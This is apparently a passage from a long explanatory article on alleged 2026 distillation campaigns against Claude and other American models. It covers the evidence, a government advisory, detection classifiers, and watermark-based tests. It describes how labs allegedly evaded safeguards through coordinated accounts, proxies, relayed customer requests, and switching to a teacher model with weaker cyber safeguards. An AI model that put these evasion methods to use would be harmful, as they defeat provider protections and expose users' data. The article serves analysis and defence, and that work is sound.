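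The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 150,000 were detailed reconstructions of Claude's reasoning, and a request for a grade yields little more than a score. A set of 150,000 reconstructions would be large compared with the 17,000 traces that greatly improved Li and colleagues' student model, but DeepSeek's flagship models were already much stronger than that model.

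### Customer requests sent on to Claude

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over 12.1 million exchanges made during 14 days in July. At that rate, about 860,000 a day, DeepSeek would have passed the February total in a little over four hours.

Much of the behaviour was also new. Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude Opus. DeepSeek allegedly selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which it recognised from text in the requests. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of defeating the protection that hides Claude's raw reasoning, and of training on Claude's responses.

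The forwarded requests included an employee's analysis of a Chinese technology company's internal documents, among them the plans for a flagship AI programme. An IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency sent requests that exposed live login details for a database. Other requests came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. Anthropic believes the customers probably didn't know where their data had gone.

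These customers were doing their own work, most of which had nothing to do with training language models. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek got realistic tasks from its customers and responses from Claude, so it didn't need to invent prompts or pay anyone to write them.

Anthropic observed the 12.1 million exchanges, but it isn't known whether DeepSeek trained on them. Anthropic doesn't say how many were forwarded customer requests and how many were attempts to extract reasoning. Forwarding could also serve to give paying customers better answers than DeepSeek's own model would. As in February, Anthropic doesn't name any DeepSeek model that trained on the data, though it does name the models in its case against Alibaba.

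### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1.

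The agencies also say that DeepSeek took data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The release dates don't fit that period. The table pairs most of the listed models with the first version of R1 or V3 released after them.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Next version of R1 or V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
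| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
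| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI products. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

Later versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated models, and it could have trained the May 2025 update to R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews. It could have trained V3.1 and V3.2 on outputs from models released after that, although GPT-5 came out only two weeks before V3.1. But DeepSeek could not have collected data from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because neither had been released. Either the period runs to at least the end of September 2025 or some entries on the list are wrong. Elsewhere the agencies describe the campaign as running since 2024 with no end date, which makes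 a mistake in the period more likely.

Of the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before DeepSeek released the original R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. Neither produced long reasoning traces like o1's. The table therefore gives almost no support to the claim that the original R1 learned to reason from American models.

The agencies' list of what DeepSeek took suggests the same thing. It includes legal work, question answering, coaching, creative and professional writing, and agentic functions (multi-step work with tools), but no mathematics. Except for one entry, writing that uses chain-of-thought drafts, the items resemble the skills in which R1 surpassed R1-Zero.

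The agencies claim that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' model development, which they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. For DeepSeek, they publish no number of exchanges, sample prompts or account records, and the only footnote in that part of the advisory is about DeepSeek's training cost. Intelligence agencies may have good reasons to withhold sources, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust. Complete logs would show what DeepSeek collected, but showing that its models depended on that material would require evidence from inside the company or tests on the models.

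The advisory may also not be independent of the companies' claims. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities and other AI laboratories, so several of the accusations may be based on the same records. Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it supports. It therefore has an interest in the accusations being believed, and DeepSeek has an interest in denying them.

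### The 5.6 million dollars

The agencies also call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading, because the figure leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, in which DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour to get 5.576 million dollars. DeepSeek said this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. Many people nevertheless repeated the figure as the whole cost of building V3. People also often misquote it as the cost of R1, whose additional training DeepSeek later put at 294,000 dollars.

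A rough calculation shows whether the number of hours is plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing the total number of operations by the reported time in seconds gives the speed of each chip:

$$\frac{6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13})}{(2.788 \times 10^{6}) \times 3600} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations per second}$$

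That is about a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is typical of large training runs. The model's design and size therefore explain the low number of hours, with no need to assume distillation.

Buying the distilled data would have added little to the quoted 5.6 million dollars. At OpenAI's list prices in late 2024, a billion tokens of output cost 10,000 dollars from GPT-4o and 60,000 dollars from o1. Ten billion tokens from GPT-4o would have cost 100,000 dollars, less than 2% of the quoted figure. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, with hired experts or its own research. That amount could be large, but the agencies don't estimate it. Most of the models on their list also came out after the version of V3 that the 5.6 million dollars applies to.

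PJ Media's *China's $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), a commentary on a conservative American site, concludes from the advisory that the $5.6 million figure left out large costs, though it grants that DeepSeek achieved real engineering efficiencies. Much of the missing cost was for research, which DeepSeek had openly excluded. The figure was accurate as DeepSeek defined it, as far as outsiders can tell, but it never measured what a newcomer would have to spend to build V3.

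### Replies in 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day. It called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. That argument doesn't address the specific charges. The American agencies allege the use of proxies to get around restrictions and terms of use, whereas DeepSeek allows anyone to download an open model such as R1 and train on its answers.

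*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. This is close to correct as a description of what the agencies published about DeepSeek.

Chinese officials had been less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments, according to a US official cited in a Reuters article in Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

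DeepSeek appears to have made no public reply to the allegations of 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) notes that the company did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory. Its statements in *Nature* concern R1 and V3-Base, so they neither confirm nor deny that it forwarded customers' requests to Claude in July 2026. DeepSeek's silence leaves Anthropic's account of those 14 days without a competing explanation, but it isn't an admission.

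In October, the technology publication *The Information* also reported that DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train a new version of its V4.1-Flash model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the claim rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published logs or training data to support it. OpenAI had announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, but it attributed the core group of accounts to people linked to Moonshot AI, not DeepSeek.

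## What providers' records show about campaigns in 2026

In 2026, American providers accused several Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek. Some of the others allegedly sent far more requests than DeepSeek did. Almost everything the public knows about these campaigns comes from the providers' records. Because a provider can't watch a rival train a student model, it has to work out who is collecting training data from the requests, the accounts that sent them and how those accounts paid.

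### Telling a campaign from ordinary use

In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt that approximates ones it had received in bulk. The prompt is an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, not summaries, supported by complete and transparent reasoning. It looks harmless on its own, and Anthropic says its purpose becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability.

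Each account may also send very little. Dividing the figures in Anthropic's September report by the number of accounts and days gives these averages:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Z.ai, cleaning reasoning transcripts | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, whole campaign | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
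| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

A programmer with a coding assistant can send 13 requests in a morning, so a limit on each account's usage would have missed Xiaomi and Moonshot entirely. A developer who runs several automated coding tools at once can send even 860 requests a day.

The provider has to find out which accounts belong together. Accounts run by one customer often share a payment card, a range of internet addresses or the software that composes their requests, and they may start and stop at the same minute. Anthropic saw shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic, and inferred that a program was spreading one stream of work over many accounts. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists other signs to monitor, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusual ratios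 of usage to price, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. The agencies say Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, which would produce such unusual ratios.

Providers also examine the content of requests. Anthropic has trained classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to recognise attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the newest as a two-stage classifier. In such designs, a fast program usually screens every request and passes any that look suspicious to a slower, more thorough one.

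### Putting a name to the accounts

Identifying who controls 1,500 accounts takes more evidence than showing that they work together. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. For Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

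Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is weak evidence by itself, because many honest customers switch to a new model the day it comes out. The match with the staff profiles is stronger evidence, though someone could fake such details. Anthropic has not published any of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them.

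One provider's records also cover only part of a campaign. The accounts reach Claude directly and through cloud companies that resell access, and the agencies describe systems that automatically switch routes when one is blocked. Companies can reconstruct a campaign by exchanging technical indicators, such as the addresses and account details that suspects use. Because Anthropic and others share these indicators, two companies that name the same culprit may not have identified it independently.

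Attribution is harder when several customers use one proxy service. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In the Alibaba case, some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A count for one company therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated that company's requests from everyone else's, and Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for doing so.

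### Honest users with the same habits

An evaluation firm that tests Claude on 20,000 programming problems might send them all in one template, perhaps from a new account that uses its whole allowance on the first day. It may ask for the reasoning to find out where the model goes wrong. Anthropic's hallmarks of distillation are massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that is valuable for training. The firm's requests have all three, as do those of an academic who has a model label a large collection of documents.

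Volume alone is a poor guide to whether a customer is training a model, even among customers who misuse the service. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That is nearly six times Xiaomi's total, but Anthropic treated the case as fraud and did not suggest that anyone was training a model.

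Checking customers' identities should help, but distillers pose as the people a provider would want to exempt. Anthropic reports that they most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It has tightened verification for all three, so honest researchers and small companies now have to prove more about themselves.

Proxy customers who aren't distilling are also at risk of losing access. In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, published a study called *Minding the Gap*. The study's online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, points out that a relay's presence doesn't prove that every customer behind it is distilling. If a student doing homework uses the same reseller as a laboratory, both lose access when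 the provider closes the accounts. Both may have broken the rules on where Claude is available, but only the laboratory was collecting training data.

In October, Anthropic put its system's false-positive rate at less than 0.1%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report doesn't say whether this is a share of requests or of accounts. If it is a share of requests, and one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, a million requests include 1,000 from distillers and 999,000 from honest users. At a rate of 0.1%, the system would flag 999 of the honest requests, so even if it caught every request from a distiller, about half of the requests it flagged would come from honest users.

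The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people, because prompts built from one template tend to get the same verdict. If evaluation firms sent one in every 1,000 honest requests, a classifier that flagged all of their requests and nobody else's would have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. We would need the false-positive rate for researchers specifically to know whether they can rely on access.

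### The counts for 2026

Anthropic published its first counts in February and much larger ones in September. Leaving out DeepSeek, they are:

| Published | Company | Period | Exchanges | Targets and uses reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | Coding, use and coordination of tools |
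| September | Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | Reasoning, relayed customer requests |
| September | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grading, data cleaning, cybersecurity |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed customer sessions, grading, writing training data |

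Alibaba's count averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, compared with 250,000 for Moonshot, 200,000 for Z.ai and 20,000 for Xiaomi. The totals aren't a fair way to rank the companies because they cover different periods, and a company with a low total may have been caught sooner.

Anthropic had already given a figure for Alibaba in June, in a letter that Reuters saw. SCSP records it as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges had fallen in May and early June, at least 122 million would remain for the last eight weeks of the later period, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after early June, or Anthropic later recognised traffic that it had first missed.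 If it had missed traffic, its counts can be several times too low when it publishes them.

Other providers have released less detail. In a tracker published early in 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini and said that such attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world. After its February letter to Congress, OpenAI linked a campaign in September to people connected with Moonshot. Two providers have therefore accused Moonshot based on their own traffic, which is better support than one company's word, even if they had exchanged indicators beforehand.

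### Grading, cleaning and writing tasks

Much of this traffic went beyond asking questions and saving the answers. In the ten days covered by the first table, Z.ai had over 3 million exchanges with Claude, most of them to clean text it had already collected. Cleaning means removing errors and putting transcripts into a consistent format so that a student model can learn from them. Z.ai also had Claude judge the outputs of other models.

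Xiaomi's campaign shows that turning a conversation into a training example can take a lot of work. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved coding sessions between customers and its own MiMo models and replayed them to Claude. The saved sessions refer to files and programs on the customers' computers, which a student model can't use. Xiaomi therefore had Claude recreate that environment from the transcript, so that a student model could attempt the same job and a program could check the result. Claude also condensed and tidied long conversations and invented others, writing both the developer's request and the reply.

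Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help build its systems for developing models and to study new model designs. These uses weren't distillation. Alibaba would have gained from the finished code even if it had never trained on Claude's text. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the 151 million exchanges went to such work.

### Customers who thought they were using another model

Anthropic says Moonshot went further than Xiaomi by showing Claude's replies to its own customers, who believed they were talking to Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The relay also sent Kimi users' data to an American company. One user, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese army, had asked Kimi to analyse footage of a particular person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Another, an engineer at a state-owned company,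 exposed internal code and working passwords.

Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to gather such material. The trial attracted developers from many countries, and most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. This timing is consistent with the suspicion, but a company might also extend a free trial because it is popular and, if short of good training data, decide only later to use its customers' sessions. The replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic says it has no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

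Relaying real customers' requests weakens one of the provider's main signals, the similarity between prompts. The data-analyst prompt stood out because thousands of others resembled it, whereas 300,000 requests from real customers vary as much as the customers do. The conversations are genuine, with natural wording and sincere purposes, so a provider has to rely on the accounts and the connection to recognise relayed requests.

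### Z.ai's switch to less protected models

Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Z.ai wanted training data on cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's researchers used public records of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to break into a practice system. They first tried using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to solve the challenges. Fable's extra safeguards against helping with hacking spoiled enough of the results that Z.ai gave up on the model. It then used another American laboratory's top model to produce solutions and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

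Anthropic says the employees switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". This wording suggests that Anthropic had seen them give that reason, though the report quotes no message in which they do.

The episode is a real case of the second teacher in the earlier worked example. Fable's safeguards kept Z.ai from using the teacher it preferred, so their benefit was whatever GLM-5.3 would have gained from Fable's answers beyond what it gained from the replacements'. Nobody has measured that difference. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model to date, a judgement that Anthropic cites and The Tribune repeats. The safeguards may have made GLM-5.3 weaker, but they didn't keep Z.ai from building a capable model. It isn't clear how much of the model's hacking ability came from distillation.

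The subject of the answers also mattered here. Fable's safeguards were meant to stop it from helping with attacks, and they hindered distillation as a side effect. They would not have blocked a request to repair a sorting function.

### Transcripts that leave no trace in the logs

A laboratory can avoid the provider's detection by buying conversations that other people have already had. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts from data vendors. The vendors got them from applications and routing services that logged and sold their users' conversations with Claude. Those users wanted the answers for themselves. SenseTime doesn't appear in the record of those conversations, and the sale may have taken place months later.

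MiniMax may have created its own source of training data. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to it, offering models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this selection that MiniMax wanted to collect its customers' exchanges for training. The inference is reasonable, but a reseller might offer the same selection because customers in China can't easily get American models elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't report finding the exchanges in a MiniMax training set.

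Providers' records also have gaps because some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no copy of their conversations. In a separate case in the September report, a platform for biologists in countries where Claude isn't available hid its content by going through a service with such an agreement. A distiller could do the same, leaving the provider with account and billing data but no prompts to compare. For all these reasons, Anthropic's counts are minimums, and they may not include resold transcripts at all.

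The same gaps affect Anthropic's latest claim. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, states that early evidence suggests new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times quotes a more specific version, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower". These are the same estimate, since a tenfold drop is 90% and a hundredfold drop is 99%. But reasoning tokens are only part of what distillers took, so the figure would miss a laboratory that switched to ordinary answers, grades or bought transcripts. If some distillers are using a route Anthropic hasn't discovered, their traffic would also be missing from the measurement, and the drop would look larger than it was.

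The range is also wide. If distillers had been collecting 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, they would now be getting between 1 billion and 10 billion. For comparison, at 10,000 tokens each, the 17,000 traces that greatly improved Li and colleagues' student model would total 170 million tokens.

### From exchanges to training data

A logged exchange doesn't prove that the company that collected it used it for training. The company may have discarded it, kept it for testing or used it to clean another text. The evidence of training varies by case. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts for fine-tuning and names the resulting models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows. It says only that Z.ai "likely" used the outputs throughout its training. SenseTime may have left the most direct evidence, because it had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and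 monitor the training runs. Anthropic's records would then cover the training as well as the data collection.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, tried to turn the February counts into amounts of text. In his newsletter Interconnects, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, that gives

$$16.4 \text{ million} \times (10{,}000 \text{ to } 25{,}000) \approx 160 \text{ to } 410 \text{ billion tokens}$$

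which he rounds to between 150 and 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times as much very reasonable. He concludes that the two companies collected enough to improve their models meaningfully in the stages after pretraining.

Under the same assumption, the September count for Alibaba comes to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is at least 75 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, and between a tenth and a quarter of all the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. No company would need that much for fine-tuning, which suggests that this calculation overstates the amount of useful material.

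One likely reason is repetition. When a model works through a long coding task, the software sends the whole history again at each step. Take an invented task with 40 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. The log then records 40 exchanges, containing

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 820{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

or 20,500 per exchange, well within Lambert's range. But only 40,000 of those tokens are different from one another, and the 40 exchanges make up a single example of how to do the job. If all of Alibaba's exchanges were like this, 151 million of them would come to about 3.8 million tasks and 151 billion tokens of distinct text. That is still a very large collection. It is also a twentieth of what the log seems to hold.

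Lambert himself calls quantity a crude measure. He writes that it is difficult to fit a teacher's outputs into an existing training process, and that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Li and colleagues' results with R1 and QwQ support him. Measuring how much Claude's text improved a Qwen model would require comparing that model with one that had the same training without the text, and only Alibaba could run that comparison.

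### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI still make the strongest claim about distillation's importance. They call it the core of the six companies' development strategy and say it considerably shortens development and reduces its cost. The size and sophistication of the campaigns show that the companies value the data highly, but not that they depend on it.

Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's report, published two days later, does not mention this in its account of Moonshot. It describes the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models and gives one unnamed distillation case as the only misuse of the company's strongest models. That case could be Z.ai's failed attempt to distill Fable. The agencies'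 list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so training on its answers involves no deception or proxy.

The lists of companies differ as well. Only the agencies' list includes StepFun, and only Anthropic's includes Xiaomi and SenseTime. This suggests that the advisory doesn't just restate Anthropic's findings, though five companies appear on both lists.

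Lambert thinks the benefits are uneven. A laboratory that lacks a training process for some skill can improve a lot by quickly distilling data from the best model for it. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve after pretraining, mainly because reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another company's model can't generate them. Based on Chinese laboratories' published research, he thinks they are very good at this kind of training.

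Lambert wrote in February, before Anthropic reported anything on the scale of Alibaba's campaign. The September report describes uses that his argument covers less well. A teacher model can supply the problems and the grades, though not the student's attempts, and Z.ai and Xiaomi allegedly used Claude for both. Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude's grades during a training run, because DeepSeek's requests came from so many scattered accounts. But grades collected beforehand can still be used to train a separate reward model.

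He also explains why the companies would want so much data even if they could manage without it. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, but instead of using their own chips to produce training text, they can pay to use another company's model. An API therefore gives them extra computing power that they pay for as they use it. On this view, large volumes of traffic show that chips are scarce in China, but are weaker evidence of whether its researchers could reach the same results alone.

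SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. It estimates from a chart that the gap was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158. SCSP accepts that China's own engineering progress is real, but warns that such data can't separate it from gains due to distillation.

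The timing is evidence against the simplest version of the agencies' claim. Most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025, only a short time after late 2024, when the agencies first place the campaigns, and the gap then grew while the alleged campaigns continued. Distillation could have kept the gap from growing faster. Earlier distillation may also have gone unnoticed, since the agencies say only that the campaigns began by late 2024.

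US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a different conclusion from the accusations on the day the advisory came out. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said, Broadband Breakfast reported. But the experiments in which a student outscored its teacher show that distilling a model doesn't rule out getting ahead of it. Lambert had already answered the same argument by pointing out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was for a time ahead of its larger Opus model, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

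### The replies and the interests behind them

Besides the Commerce Ministry's statement, China's Foreign Ministry said the country's AI development results from "high-level self-reliance and strength in science and technology", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In that response, the ministry disputed how much of the development distillation explains but didn't address whether distillation took place. The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, and Alibaba and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press. Alibaba also hadn't answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it asked about Anthropic's letter in June.

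*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic by a company that wants to keep its monopoly. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation too. Tian questions Anthropic's motives, but neither he nor anyone else quoted in the dispute has offered a different explanation of the traffic.

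Anthropic has reasons to estimate the importance of distillation generously. Chinese models compete with Claude at lower prices, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress. Anthropic argued in February that China's rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and so doesn't show that chip controls are ineffective. The more of that progress distillation explains, the more effective the controls appear. Lambert has an opposing interest, because he builds open models with large amounts of synthetic data and would be worse off under strict rules about training on other models' outputs.

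Anthropic also had a financial reason to leave distillers' accounts open, however, because distillers pay for at least some of their requests. The Tribune reports that the company says its new safeguards have turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

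## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

A provider can record the text it sends a customer, but not what the customer does with it. If the customer trained a model on that text, the model's answers may contain evidence of it, and anyone who can prompt the model can study them. Several research groups have built tests that need little or nothing from the model's developer beyond this access.

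### Signs that prove little

People usually first notice that a model names the wrong company as its maker. This may come from web text in the training data, as with DeepSeek's V3. A distiller can also keep the student from naming the teacher's maker by deleting every sentence that names the teacher, or by adding examples in which the student names its own maker. A developer who did not distill but filtered web pages carelessly may therefore look guiltier than a careful distiller.

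A similar style is no better as evidence, because two models may have learned it from the same public datasets or the same base model. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) distilled four teacher models into 64 students, all of which take images as well as text. They then tested seven existing methods that measure general similarity by comparing two models' parameters, internal activity or answers. They used a standard score, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen distilled model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5. All seven scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

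Those methods are designed to detect modified copies of a model, and they mostly detect a shared origin. Six of the seven gave a similarity above 0.95 between Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which come from different companies but use the same underlying language model.

Huang and colleagues did better with a relative measure. The suspect and four unrelated models answer the same 200 questions, and the teacher assigns a probability to each answer. If the teacher consistently assigns higher probabilities to the suspect's answers than to the other models' answers, the suspect may be its student. The comparison cancels out the effect of easy questions, which every model answers in much the same way. This method scored 0.85 and caught 33% of the students while wrongly flagging 1% of models that weren't students. The detection rate fell to between 10% and 19% when the researchers changed the suspect's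 system prompt, its sampling settings or the documents available to it.

An accusation also needs a known error rate. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, object that most earlier methods report only a similarity score or a ranking of possible teachers. A statistical test instead produces a p-value, the probability that a model not trained on the other's outputs would score at least as high as the suspected model. If an examiner accuses only models with a p-value of 0.001 or less, and the test works as intended, the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

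### How a student picks up a watermark

A provider can deliberately put a pattern into its text instead of looking for accidental resemblance. A keyed watermark does this by choosing between words that would work equally well. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) gives the example of calling the weather "overcast" instead of "grey".

In one widely studied scheme, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens of the text and uses the result to put half the vocabulary on a "green list". It then raises the model's scores for the green tokens slightly before drawing the next one. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so readers see no favourite words. Someone with the key can reconstruct every list and count the green tokens. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious formula for the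 p-value when a fraction $g$ of $n$ tokens is green and chance would give half:

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

If 560 of 1,000 tokens are green, $p$ is about 0.0007.

Other schemes leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged on average. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described one in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token $v$ a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the software picks the token with the largest value of $r_v^{1/p(v)}$, where $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for it. Suppose the teacher gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The values are then

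$$0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31 \qquad 0.8^{1/0.4} \approx 0.57$$

and the software writes "overcast". Over many different keys, "grey" would still win 60% of the time.

A student can inherit a watermark's pattern because the provider doesn't change its key with every sentence. If the watermark's numbers depend only on the previous token, "overcast" gets 0.8 and "grey" gets 0.5 every time the previous word is "was". The student's training text then contains "overcast" after "was" more often than the teacher's probabilities alone would produce. The student learns this skewed preference without the key or any sign that a watermark exists.

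*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Tom Sander and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a language model on another model's watermarked outputs leaves detectable traces of the watermark in the new model. The term "radioactive" comes from earlier work on images, in which marked pictures left a measurable trace in the models trained on them.

The student's version of the pattern is much fainter than the teacher's. If only 51% of its tokens were green, reaching a p-value of 0.001 would take about 35,000 tokens by the formula above. Detection also depends on the window, the number of preceding tokens that determine the pattern. An exact run of three tokens is much rarer than a single common word like "was", so with a three-token window the student sees each skewed choice less often in training, and an examiner finds fewer places to look for it afterwards. Providers still have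 a reason to prefer longer windows, because short contexts repeat more often, which makes the pattern easier for outsiders to find.

When a suspect model is available only through an API, Sander and colleagues test it by counting the tokens in its output that the watermark key favours. They include a token only if its context (the tokens just before it) also occurs in the teacher's watermarked text, and they count each combination of context and token once.

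### Watermark basins

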